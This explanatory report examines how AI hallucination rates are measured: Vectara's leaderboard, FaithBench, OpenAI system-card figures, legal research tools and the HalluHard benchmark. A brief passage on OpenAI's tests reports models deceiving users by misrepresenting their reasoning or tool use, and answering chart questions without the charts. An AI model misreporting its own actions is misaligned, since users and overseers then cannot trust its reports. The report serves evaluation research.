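By 2025, so many models had clustered at the top of the leaderboard that it was hard to rank them. Vectara gave this as a reason for building a new set of 7,731 articles. AI CERTs, a certification company, dates the set to 19 November 2025. The articles are up to 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) long and cover ten subjects, including law, medicine, finance and sport. Vectara classes 3,792 of them as low complexity, such as a news feature on panic attacks, and 3,939 as high complexity, such as a page from a processor's reference manual. The company keeps the articles private.

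Vectara also changed the prompt, which now tells the model not to infer anything, limits the summary to 20 percent of the article's length, and gives the model a sentence to use when it cannot summarize the article.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate at launch, 3.3 percent. Google's newly released Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6 percent and missed the top 25. Vectara limited that list to models that answered at least 95 percent of the time, so a listed model could still skip up to one article in twenty. Four models can be compared across the two sets.

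| Model | Original set, August 2025 | New set, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | above 10% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4% to 4.9%, depending on reasoning effort | above 10% |
| Grok 4 | 4.8% | above 10% |

The new test set changed the models' ranking as well as their hallucination rates. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did slightly better than Flash-Lite on the original set, but its rate on the new one is at least three times Flash-Lite's. The new rates therefore couldn't have been predicted by multiplying the old ones by a constant, and a buyer who relied on the original leaderboard might have picked the worse model for long technical documents.

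Newer models score well above 2 percent on this set, at least in the March 2026 figures that Intelligibberish's *The Hallucination Showdown* (2026) attributes to Vectara. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a hallucination rate of 10.4 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a rate of 10.6 percent. These figures are second-hand, from a website that compares chatbots.

### Why the rates rose

Vectara changed the articles' length and subjects, the prompt and the permitted length of the summaries all at once. It apparently changed the judge as well. The August 2025 results came from HHEM-2.1, while *hallucination-leaderboard*, a profile of the project by the software company DEV.co, names HHEM-2.3 as the current version.

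The best-supported explanation for the higher rates is the articles themselves. Vectara divided the new set by complexity and found consistently higher rates for complex articles. It also sorted the articles into ten groups by length, and the rate generally rose with length. Average rates differed between subjects too. Every model had the same prompt and judge within the new set, so the changes to the prompt and judge can't explain these differences.

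That does not show which property of the articles matters. Complex articles may also be longer, and the announcement does not compare long and short articles of equal complexity. HHEM, the judge, may also make more mistakes on long or technical text, and the announcement includes no human check of its judgments on the new articles. On the original passages, *FaithBench* found that some models hallucinated more on short passages because they tended to add details. But it had very few passages longer than 400 words, so the two findings may apply to different length ranges.

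Longer summaries could also account for a large part of the rise, since a summary with more claims is more likely to contain an unsupported one. If 0.4 percent of claims are unsupported and errors are independent, 2.0 percent of summaries with 5 claims will contain at least one error, compared with 11.3 percent of summaries with 30. The 20 percent limit allows about 43 words for an article of 217 words and 1,000 words for an article of 5,000. Models may not use the extra length, and Vectara's announcement breaks the rates down by subject, complexity and article length but not by summary length.

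An earlier change in the judge's version gives some idea of how much a new judge can affect scores. Intel's *Do Smaller Models Hallucinate More?* quotes scores from an earlier state of the leaderboard, apparently from the time of HHEM-1.0, when GPT-4 had a hallucination rate of 3 percent and Google's Gemini Pro had 4.8 percent. In the HHEM-2.1 results of August 2025, GPT-4 had 1.8 percent and Gemini Pro had 7.7 percent. Developers sometimes update a model without renaming it, so the change of judge may not explain the whole difference. Still, GPT-4 went from failing a 2 percent ceiling to passing it on what was supposed to be the same task.

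Shifts of one to three points are too small to explain gpt-oss-120b's rise from 2.4 percent to more than 10 percent. The harder articles and longer summaries probably caused most of the increase, but the published results don't show how much each contributed. Vectara's announcement doesn't report running HHEM-2.3 on the old summaries, which would isolate the effect of the judge, or using the new prompt on the old documents, which would isolate the effect of the prompt.

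### FaithBench: the summaries that detectors disagree on

Vectara researchers and academic colleagues built *FaithBench* to test how well automatic detectors do on difficult cases. They started with the original leaderboard's passages and ten models' summaries of them. Five detectors classified each summary: HHEM-2.1-Open (the downloadable version), two detectors from Google, and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo acting as judges. The researchers called a summary challenging if the detectors disagreed about it, and they kept passages with at least seven challenging summaries out of ten. After they removed passages that were garbled or needed specialist knowledge of sports, 75 passages and 750 summaries remained.

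Eleven people then marked every suspicious stretch of text. At least two of them read each summary, and they gave each stretch one of three labels:

- Unwanted: a clear hallucination that contradicts the passage, or that adds something neither inferable from it nor factual. If the passage reports that someone ordered a pizza, a summary calling the pizza yummy is in this class.
- Benign: a clear hallucination that a reader would accept, such as adding President Biden's first name.
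- Questionable: a case on which reasonable readers may differ, such as rounding a delay of 2 hours 45 minutes to "almost 3 hours".

Each summary took the worst label that any annotator gave to any part of it. After discussion, annotators agreed reasonably well on which summaries were clean and which were unwanted, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.749 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Alpha fell to 0.582 when questionable cases were treated as a third class. When annotators worked alone, agreement was sometimes as low as 0, even though most of them were specialists in detecting hallucinations.

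The rates and the ranking both depend on which labels are counted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had unwanted hallucinations in 48 percent of its summaries, which tied it for third among the ten models. When questionable and benign cases were also counted, its rate was 83 percent and it ranked seventh, because it often added correct background information. These percentages apply only to the difficult summaries.

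The detectors did badly on balanced accuracy, the measure that *FaithBench* reports. It is the average of the share of hallucinated summaries that a detector catches and the share of sound summaries that it passes. Random guessing gives 50 percent. The best detector, RAGAS, which splits a summary into claims and has GPT-4o check them, reached 62.3 percent. HHEM-2.1 reached 55.3 percent and HHEM-2.1-Open reached 52.0 percent. For nine of the 13 detectors, more than 70 percent of the errors were unwanted hallucinations that the detector passed as consistent.

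This is partly because HHEM-2.1-Open helped to choose the summaries, which puts it at a disadvantage, just as filtering questions against a model does to that model. On three other datasets with human labels, Tamber and colleagues found balanced accuracies of 64 to 77 percent for HHEM-2.1-Open, which is clearly better than guessing but far from what a ceiling of 2 percent would require.

### Hallucinations that the leaderboard missed

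Because *FaithBench* drew its passages from the original leaderboard, its human labels allow a rough check on the leaderboard's rates. Annotators found unwanted hallucinations in 30 of GPT-4o's 75 summaries. Even if all of its other summaries were flawless, those 30 would make up about 3 percent of a set of 1,000, but the leaderboard listed GPT-4o at 1.5 percent. The same calculation gives a minimum hallucination rate higher than the listed rate for five of the ten models.

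| Model | Rate on the leaderboard (HHEM-2.1) | Summaries with unwanted hallucinations in FaithBench | Minimum rate over about 1,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 30 of 75 | 3.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.9% | 33 of 75 | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.8% | 55 of 75 | 5.5% |
| Phi-3 mini | 4.0% | 49 of 75 | 4.9% |
| Command-R | 4.9% | 51 of 75 | 5.1% |

The two models that scored below 2 percent would both be above it by these human labels. Choosing difficult cases for FaithBench does not change this, because it raises the percentage of faulty summaries within FaithBench but not their number in the full set.

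Caution is needed because the leaderboard's August 2025 results may include newer summaries than those the annotators read, and because the human standard was strict. One annotator marked a summary as unwanted for describing "cases" as cases of "the disease" in a passage about the number of confirmed cases in China in February 2020. Many readers would accept that wording. A single annotator's label was also enough to mark a summary as unwanted. When Tamber and colleagues used the majority label instead, the number of unwanted summaries across all ten models fell from 424 to 396. A reduction of that size would still leave GPT-4o well above 2 percent.

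### A better judge and higher rates

Tamber and colleagues responded by building another judge, FaithJudge, which gives OpenAI's language model o3-mini people's annotations of other summaries of the same article before it assesses a new one. On FaithBench, FaithJudge reached a balanced accuracy of 84 percent. It caught 322 of 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 sound ones. When ranking the ten models, it put 6 of the 45 possible pairs in a different order from the human ranking, compared with 16 for the HHEM leaderboard.

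The rates that FaithJudge produces are much higher, as figures from the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) show.

| Model | Original leaderboard | FaithJudge leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 0.8% | 12.52% |
| GPT-4.5 preview | 1.2% | 11.94% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.0% | 11.94% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.4% | 16.05% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 7.7% | 9.78% |

DeepSeek R1-0528 has the highest rate of the five on one leaderboard and the lowest on the other. The difference isn't all due to the judge. FaithJudge's test material combines the FaithBench articles with tasks from another dataset, such as answering questions and describing a business from structured data. The researchers left out items from that dataset on which no earlier model had hallucinated, and they count invalid responses as hallucinations.

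A tester could not use FaithJudge to certify a rate of 2 percent either. It flagged 13 percent of the sound summaries in FaithBench, so on similar material a system that never hallucinated would appear to have a rate of about 13 percent. On the original set, HHEM flagged only 0.7 percent of Gemini 2.0 Flash's summaries, so it can't have raised many false alarms there, but it may have missed many hallucinations. A tester can correct for a judge's errors, but only after measuring them on the same kind of documents.

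A tester therefore has to check the summaries the judge passed as well as those it flagged. Random sampling is slow because, if 1.5 percent of the passed summaries contain a missed hallucination, a sample of 100 will include only one or two on average. Checking the summaries on which several detectors disagree is much quicker. In FaithBench, 57 percent of such summaries had an unwanted hallucination, and reading 75 of them was enough to show that GPT-4o's rate was at least twice its published score.

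## OpenAI's factuality reports: wrong claims and answers with at least one

OpenAI tests its models on the kinds of questions people ask ChatGPT and checks the answers against the open web, whereas Vectara's test checks a summary against one document. In August and December 2025, OpenAI reported error rates per claim and per answer, and the choice between them can decide whether a model meets a 2 percent ceiling. In the December results, 0.8 percent of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were wrong, but 5.8 percent of its answers contained a major error. By September 2026, OpenAI was testing on conversations that users had flagged for errors, and those results can't be compared with the earlier ones.

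### How OpenAI measured GPT-5

OpenAI publishes a system card, a report on safety tests, when it releases a major model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes this procedure:

1. OpenAI took prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, and each model answered them with web browsing on.
2. A grader, itself a language model with web access, extracted the factual claims from each answer and looked for minor and major errors.
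3. OpenAI calculated the share of claims with an error of either kind, and the share of answers with at least one major error.

The two rates therefore differ in the severity of the errors they count, as well as in unit. A wrong date that the grader considers minor raises the claim-level rate but not the output-level one. The card's section on hallucinations doesn't define a major error, so an outside tester could not apply the same filter.

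OpenAI reported results for gpt-5-thinking, which reasons at length before it answers, and its predecessor, o3, as well as for the faster gpt-5-main and its predecessor, GPT-4o. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Wrong claims | Answers with a major wrong claim | Correct claims per answer | Answers with any wrong claim if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
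| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 29% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 48% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 66% |

To check the grader, OpenAI had people judge claims the grader had extracted, and they agreed with it 75 percent of the time. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. This is some reason to trust the ranking of the models, especially where the gap is as wide as that between o3 and gpt-5-thinking, but it is not enough to establish a rate of 4.5 percent, because the grader and the people disagreed on a quarter of the claims.

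The checked claims were probably also unusual. If most of the disagreements were over errors that the grader flagged and people had missed, the grader must have flagged more than 12.5 percent of all the claims in the check, nearly three times its rate for gpt-5-thinking. The claims may have come from weaker models, or OpenAI may have chosen doubtful ones. Either way, the 75 percent figure is weak evidence of how often the grader is wrong on a typical answer from gpt-5-thinking.

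OpenAI also tested long answers to prompts from two public benchmarks, LongFact, which asks for detail about things or concepts, and FActScore, which asks for biographies. The grader, o3, listed the claims in each answer, checked them on the web in batches of ten, and marked each one true, false or unsure. It found that gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many errors as o3, with or without browsing. Because o3 graded its own answers as well as its successor's, any bias towards its own work would have narrowed that gap.

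Claim-level rates vary with the kind of claim. According to HumanProgress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 Hallucinates Less Than Previous Models Do*, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 hallucinated 0.8 percent of claims on LongFact. The same article reports that GPT-5 got 39 percent of its citations wrong when it answered computer science research questions without internet access. A law firm or university that mostly needs citations would learn little from the LongFact rate.

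### Why 4.5 percent of claims and 4.8 percent of answers can both be right

For gpt-5-thinking, the share of claims that are wrong and the share of answers with at least one wrong claim seem too close together at first. An average answer has 7.2 correct claims, which make up 95.5 percent of its total, so it has about 7.5 claims, and 100 answers contain about 34 wrong ones. If those errors were independent, about 29 of those answers would have at least one, but OpenAI counted fewer than five.

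Clustering alone could not explain this gap. If every wrong claim were in one of those 4.8 answers, each would have about seven wrong claims, which is nearly all the claims in an average answer. Some answers are wrong from start to finish, but it is hard to believe that almost all faulty answers are. The severity filter must therefore account for some of the gap.

Counting only major errors could explain the output-level rate of 4.8 percent without any clustering. If errors are independent, that rate requires about 0.65 percent of claims to contain a major error, or one in seven of the wrong claims. That proportion is plausible, but errors probably do cluster. The best available evidence on clustering comes from the multilingual benchmark *MUCH*.

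About half the claims in its faulty samples were wrong. Samples averaged 4.26 claims, and 60.4 percent of samples had at least one error. If errors were independent, only about 32 percent of the claims in a faulty sample of that length would be wrong. Variation in length can raise that figure somewhat, though probably not to 50 percent. Errors also cluster within a single model's samples, so the clustering does not come only from mixing good models with bad ones. Llama 3.1 8B had errors in 48.8 percent of its samples, and 42.4 percent of the claims in those samples were wrong, compared with about 30 percent under independence at the same average length.

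*MUCH* probably exaggerates the effect. It used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to label every claim and kept a sample only if the two models agreed on all of them. A long answer with one doubtful detail is more likely to fail that test than a short answer that is plainly right or wrong. By the benchmark's totals, the 1,575 discarded samples averaged 8.5 claims, twice the average for the samples it kept. The models tested were also small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the questions came from a set designed to make such models hallucinate.

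If gpt-5-thinking nonetheless followed the same pattern, with half the claims wrong in each faulty answer, the 34 wrong claims would fall in about nine of every 100 answers. About half of those nine would need to contain a major error to match the published 4.8 percent. The share of answers with any wrong claim could plausibly be between about 9 and 29 percent. OpenAI did not publish that share, which is the output-level rate that a ceiling on "at least one unsupported claim" would use.

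The severity filter also affects the comparison between models. For every 100 wrong claims, gpt-5-thinking had about 14 answers with a major error, while the other three models had between 18 and 21. Its errors were either less serious or more concentrated in a few answers. This is why its reduction relative to o3 was larger for answers with a major error (78 percent) than for wrong claims (65 percent).

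These percentages are easy to mix up. The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-5 Is Here* reported that GPT-5's hallucination rate was 65 percent lower than o3's and gave the rates as 4.8 and 22 percent. Those are the shares of answers with at least one wrong claim, and GPT-5's is 78 percent lower. The 65 percent reduction is in the share of claims that were wrong, which was 4.5 percent for GPT-5 and 12.7 percent for o3.

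### GPT-5.2 and the change in the numbers

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) used the same two measures for GPT-5.2, again on prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations. Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 Slashes Hallucinations by 40%* gives the values with browsing on. Stephenvantran's *GPT‑5.2* (2025) relays a third set of figures from the news site Mashable and calls them only hallucination rates. They are probably the share of answers with at least one wrong claim when browsing is off, since Samaa TV's *GPT-5.2 released* reports that GPT-5.2's rate drops from 10.9 percent to 5.8 percent with web access.

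| Model | Wrong claims, browsing on | Answers with a major error, browsing on | Probable output-level rate, browsing off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% | 16.8% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% | 12.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% | 10.9% |

If that reading is right, GPT-5.1 was worse than GPT-5 with browsing but better without it. ChatGPT browses by default, but many companies that build products on OpenAI's models send queries without browsing tools. These companies would have to test the model as they intend to use it, because the rate for GPT-5.2 nearly doubles without browsing.

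The first row of the table is also hard to reconcile with the August results. In four months, GPT-5 Thinking's claim-level rate fell from 4.5 to 1.1 percent, while its output-level rate rose from 4.8 to 7.3 percent. A better model would normally improve on both measures, so a change in the test is more likely. The answers may have become longer, or the grader may have split them into more claims or counted more errors as major. If the number of answers with a major error per wrong claim had stayed the same as in August, answers would have needed about 47 claims each to produce the December rates, up from 7.5.

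OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* gives details that may help explain why the August and December figures differ. OpenAI set reasoning effort to the maximum, turned on a search tool, and used models to detect errors. The announcement also says claim-level rates are "far lower" than response-level rates because most responses contain many claims. That fits the December figures, but in August the two rates for GPT-5 were only 0.3 points apart. OpenAI also warns in the system card that its comparison figures use the latest versions of older models and may differ from the values at launch. Whatever the cause, GPT-5.2's 0.8 percent can be compared with the 1.1 percent for GPT-5 in the same table but not with the 4.5 percent from August.

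Reports of GPT-5.2's improvement differ. OpenAI said in its announcement that answers with errors were 30 percent less common than with GPT-5.1 Thinking, but in the system card it said the new model was on par with its predecessors or slightly better. Aigazine's output-level rates imply a reduction of 34 percent.

### The same models against a 2 percent ceiling

In August, no model passed under either definition. In December, every model passed on claims and failed on answers.

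| Results | At most 2% of claims wrong | At most 2% of answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o3, gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking, August 2025 | All fail (4.5% to 12.9%) | All fail (4.8% to 22.0%) |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 Thinking, December 2025 | All pass (0.8% to 1.5%) | All fail (5.8% to 8.8%) |

GPT-5 Thinking appears in both rows, failing the claim-level ceiling in August and passing it in December. If a contract specified only "a hallucination rate below 2 percent, measured on typical prompts", the supplier could cite the December result. To meet the output-level ceiling, GPT-5.2 would have to cut its share of answers with at least one wrong claim by about two thirds. If the length of its answers and the distribution of its errors stayed the same, its claim-level rate would then be about 0.3 percent.

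A ceiling that also counted minor errors would be even harder to meet. Every answer with a major error has at least one wrong claim, so the share of answers with any wrong claim must be at least as high as the output-level rates in the table.

OpenAI also reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking, with browsing on, had a hallucination rate below 1 percent in each of five subject areas: business and marketing research, finance and tax, law and regulation, academic essays, and news. Since 5.8 percent of its answers overall had a major error, this is almost certainly the share of claims that were wrong, not the share of answers with an error. A buyer who read "less than 1 percent in legal and regulatory questions" as the chance of getting a faulty answer would probably underestimate that chance several times over.

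### Ordinary prompts and prompts chosen for past errors

These rates all come from ordinary prompts, but the GPT-5 card also included SimpleQA, a set of short questions that OpenAI had filtered against versions of GPT-4. Without web access, gpt-5-thinking answered 40 percent of the questions wrongly and GPT-4o 52 percent. Those figures are about eight times the output-level rate on ordinary prompts for gpt-5-thinking, but only two and a half times for GPT-4o. Browsing accounts for some of the difference, but no fixed factor converts a SimpleQA result into a rate for everyday use.

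OpenAI's measurements of deception allow a cleaner comparison. OpenAI defines deception as an answer that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. Deception overlaps with hallucination because it includes made-up facts and citations, but it also covers false reports about tool use. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI measured deception on production traffic and on prompts representative of traffic that had elicited it before.

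| Model | Deception in production traffic | Deception on prompts chosen for past deception |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 7.7% | 11.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 1.6% | 5.4% |

The deception rate on the adversarial set was 1.5 times the rate in ordinary use for GPT-5.1 and 3.4 times for GPT-5.2. With a 2 percent ceiling on deception, GPT-5.2 would pass in ordinary use but fail on the adversarial set.

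In another test in the same card, OpenAI removed the images from questions about charts and recorded how often the models tried to answer anyway. GPT-5.2 did so 54 percent of the time when the prompt left the form of the answer open, and 88.8 percent of the time when it had strict requirements such as "Only output an integer". GPT-5.1 did so about 34 percent of the time in both cases. OpenAI attributes the result to GPT-5.2 putting the format instruction ahead of abstaining. An adversarial set with many such prompts would therefore make GPT-5.2 look much worse relative to GPT-5.1 than a set without them.

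OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) has no hallucination section among its baseline safety evaluations. It does describe how OpenAI estimated how often the model's answers would break its content rules or deceive the user. OpenAI took de-identified conversations typical of recent ChatGPT use, had GPT-5.4 write a new final answer to each, and labeled the answers automatically. The same procedure with a factuality grader would estimate the hallucination rate in ordinary use before a model's release, though OpenAI cautions that usage changes over time and that it can't reproduce every real setting.

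The newsletter writer karozieminski reports that claims by GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, were right about 23 percent more often than GPT-5.4's, but that the chance of an answer containing any mistake fell by only 3 percent. The first figure probably means 23 percent fewer wrong claims, because a model that was already right more than 81 percent of the time could not be right 23 percent more often. Karozieminski attributes the difference to GPT-5.5 including more facts in its answers. If error rates are low, the two figures imply about a quarter more claims per answer. The improvement would be noticeable to a user who checks every claim but hardly to one who relies on whole answers.

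OpenAI also compared a faster model, GPT-5.5 Instant, with GPT-5.3 Instant. Peters reports in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%* that the newer model made 52.5 percent fewer hallucinated claims on high-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance, and 37.3 percent fewer inaccurate claims in difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. Relative reductions can't be compared with a ceiling unless the starting rate is known. A cut of 52.5 percent would bring a claim-level rate of 4 percent down to 1.9 percent, which is under a 2 percent ceiling, but would bring a rate of 5 percent down only to 2.4 percent, which is over it.

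By September 2026, OpenAI's main factuality test used conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged factual errors. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often Astra makes any error when responding in these conversations and how often it repeats the error the user flagged. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, particularly at low reasoning settings. OpenAI warns that these error rates are not estimates of production rates, which should be much lower.

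This test uses harder prompts than the one for GPT-5.2, and its output-level rate counts any error, not just major ones. Both changes would raise the rate even if the model had stayed the same, so a result above 5.8 percent would not show that Astra is less reliable than GPT-5.2.

Choosing conversations by past errors also affects the comparison between Astra and Sol. If Sol made some of the flagged errors, the test favors Astra, just as filtering questions against one model favors the others. Even Sol would repeat only some of those errors if it answered again, because its answers vary between attempts. Users can report only errors they notice, so the set probably has too few mistakes that only a specialist would recognize.

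Shorter answers can lower the new output-level rate too. OpenAI later added results for a cheaper model, GPT-6 Sol, which also made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol. On HealthBench, a separate test of health conversations, its answers averaged 977 characters, compared with 1,764 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If its answers to the flagged conversations shrank as much, and the number of claims fell in proportion, answers that used to have ten claims would have about 5.5. At a constant claim-level rate of 1 percent, their output-level rate would fall from 9.6 percent to 5.4 percent. Astra's answers on HealthBench were about as long as GPT-5.6 Sol's, so shorter answers are a less likely explanation for its improvement. In August 2025, OpenAI had published the number of correct claims per answer next to its error rates, which let readers see whether a model had become more accurate or only briefer.

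## Legal research tools and HalluHard: checking each claim against its source

OpenAI's grader can look for evidence anywhere on the web. If an answer cites its sources, a checker can ask more narrowly whether each source exists and whether it supports the claim. A system can do much better on the first question than on the second. In 2024, legal research tools advertised as avoiding hallucinations gave faulty answers to between 17 and 33 percent of test questions, often while citing real cases. HalluHard, a 2026 benchmark that reuses some of those questions, found a similar weakness in general chatbots. Web search removed most of the faulty references but left many claims that the cited source did not support. All of these rates are well above 2 percent, and HalluHard's judge is not accurate enough to confirm a rate that low.

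### Legal tools advertised as free of hallucinations

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, dominate the American market for legal research. Both sell RAG tools that answer lawyers' questions from the company's own database. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" legal citations, and a Thomson Reuters executive said that RAG "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested these claims with 202 questions:

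- 80 general research questions, some of them from practice bar exams
- 70 questions on points where courts differ or the law has changed
- 30 questions about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion
- 22 questions with a false premise, such as a request for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise fall on solar panels

Magesh and colleagues preregistered the study, filing the questions before they ran the test. They meant the questions to be hard, so the set is adversarial, but they did not choose questions based on whether the tools failed them. The set therefore avoids the distortion that filtering caused in TruthfulQA and SimpleQA.

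The researchers graded each answer as a whole by hand, which gives an output-level rate. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained any false information, or if it was correct but cited an authority that did not support it. Magesh and colleagues call the second kind "misgrounded". In their example, a correct statement that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. They counted refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete.

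| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

A 2 percent ceiling would have allowed four hallucinated answers out of 202. Lexis+ AI gave about 34 and Westlaw about 67. Ask Practical Law AI, which searches practical guides instead of case law, had the same hallucination rate as Lexis+ AI only because it so rarely gave a complete answer. Its complete answers were wrong almost half the time.

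Checking that the cited case exists would miss many of the errors. Westlaw's tool stated that the Supreme Court had established a rule about loan collateral in *Robers v. U.S.*, when the court had held the opposite. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land as if it were in force and cited the decision that struck it down. When asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI named a real case that another judge had decided.

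The preprint of *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) sorts the hallucinated answers by cause. Poor retrieval contributed to 47 percent of them for Lexis+ AI but only 20 percent for Westlaw. Faulty reasoning contributed to 61 percent for Westlaw, which often found relevant documents but misread them. For example, it presented a company's statement about property in the online game Second Life as the court's own view. Better search would therefore probably help Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw. These attributions are partly guesswork, because the researchers could see which documents a tool retrieved but not which passages the model received.

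Answer length also affects the hallucination rate. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219. Leaving out incomplete answers, the rates were 44 percent for Westlaw and 21 percent for Lexis+ AI. If the number of claims grows in proportion to length and errors are independent, Lexis+ AI's rate would be about 31 percent if its answers were as long as Westlaw's. Length would then explain a little under half of the gap, so Westlaw's tool probably also made more errors per claim.

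### What the vendors objected to

The first version of the study, from May 2024, covered Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's main research tool. Thomson Reuters objected that the researchers had tested the wrong product, according to LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024). Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, replied that they had asked for access to the Westlaw tool three times without success. Thomson Reuters then provided access. The objection was fair, but in the new test the Westlaw tool hallucinated nearly twice as often as Lexis+ AI, according to LawSites' *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024).

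LexisNexis pointed out that it had released an improved version in late April 2024, after the test. That is a good reason not to apply the 17 percent figure to later versions, but it does not change the result for the version lawyers were using at the time.

The vendors also disagreed with the definition. A LexisNexis executive said that the company's own analysis showed a much lower rate and that the researchers had defined hallucination more broadly. LexisNexis' *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* says that the company's promise is "not perfection" but that all linked citations are free of hallucinations. In the Thomson Reuters remark about "nearly zero", Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, was referring only to made-up case names and statutes. Dahn (2024), in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, later proposed replacing the word "hallucination"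 with "error", since many people take a hallucination to be a fabrication.

Magesh and colleagues answer that, on the narrow definition, a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would be free of hallucinations. They also consider a real but misleading citation more dangerous than an invented one because it is harder to spot. They are right that the narrow definition is a poor guide for a lawyer who relies on the answer, but it does measure how often a tool invents citations. A tool could meet a 2 percent ceiling on invented citations while many of its real citations fail to support its claims, so a contract has to name which of the two problems it limits.

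Thomson Reuters also objected that the study included types of question its customers rarely or never ask. It said that its own tests, on hundreds of real research questions graded by at least two lawyers, showed an accuracy of about 90 percent. In the 2024 preprint, Magesh and colleagues accept that their rate is not an estimate for all legal queries. They wanted to find out whether RAG had solved the hallucination problem, as the vendors claimed, and only the vendors know what lawyers ask.

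The tools were most accurate on the questions with false premises, so the trick questions don't explain the high rates. Hallucinations were also common on general research questions, the main use of these products. The Thomson Reuters figure of 90 percent accuracy wouldn't meet a 2 percent ceiling either, unless at least four fifths of the inaccurate answers were incomplete rather than hallucinated.

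The grading was accurate enough to show that the tools' hallucination rates exceeded 2 percent, but not to confirm a rate that low. A fourth person, who had not seen the first labels, regraded 48 of the answers and agreed with 85.4 percent of the labels. If the same 14.6 percent disagreement applied to each tool, and every disputed label had wrongly marked a sound answer as a hallucination, the rate would still be about 2.4 percent for Lexis+ AI and about 18 percent for Westlaw.

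### HalluHard: conversations with required citations

In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) extended this kind of test to general chatbots and to conversations. They wanted a benchmark that would stay hard for models with web search, because existing tests such as SimpleQA and LongFact had become too easy.

HalluHard has 950 opening questions, 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Most of the legal questions come from Magesh and colleagues. A language model wrote another 50 from past California bar exams, and a law student checked them. GPT-5-mini wrote the research questions from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023, half with 5 to 30 citations and half with more than 1,000. GPT-5-mini also wrote the medical questions, from published guidelines.

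After each of the first two answers, another model generates a natural follow-up question based on the conversation, so every conversation has three turns. Except in programming tasks, the prompt requires the model under test to cite sources in the text for its factual claims, so that the judge has a specific document to check.

### How the judge works

Many earlier tests of long answers used SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which was released with LongFact. SAFE splits an answer into claims, runs up to five Google searches for each one, and has a language model decide whether the results support it. SAFE reads only the snippets on the results page, which are often enough to check facts in an encyclopedia but not a detail in the middle of a paper.

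Fan and colleagues give an example from particle physics, in which an answer cited a review article for a claim about a rare particle decay. SAFE rejected the claim because the snippets showed only that the review covered the general topic. The HalluHard judge found the passage in the article and accepted it. The judge has four steps:

1. **Extraction.** A language model picks out claims that the answer ties to a cited source. It skips sources that the answer lists without saying what they show.
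2. **Search.** For each claim, a planning model writes a search query and gets five candidate sources. It selects some to open in full, typically up to two web pages and one PDF, and decides whether it needs to search again. It can search five times at most.
3. **Selection.** The system divides the full texts into blocks and keeps the ones most relevant to the claim, up to about 1,500 words.
4. **Verdict.** GPT-5-mini decides whether the source exists as cited and, separately, whether it supports the content. The claim is a hallucination if either check fails. If the judge can't decide, a model that can search the web on its own takes over.

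One claim that the judge marked as a hallucination described SimpleQA as a set of questions on "time-sensitive knowledge". The citation was correct and passed the first check, but the claim failed the second because SimpleQA requires answers that do not change over time.

Under the instructions for legal claims, a citation with the wrong year or page fails on source and then automatically on content. Partial support counts as no support. Abstentions do not count as hallucinations, and neither do claims whose source the judge cannot open for technical reasons.

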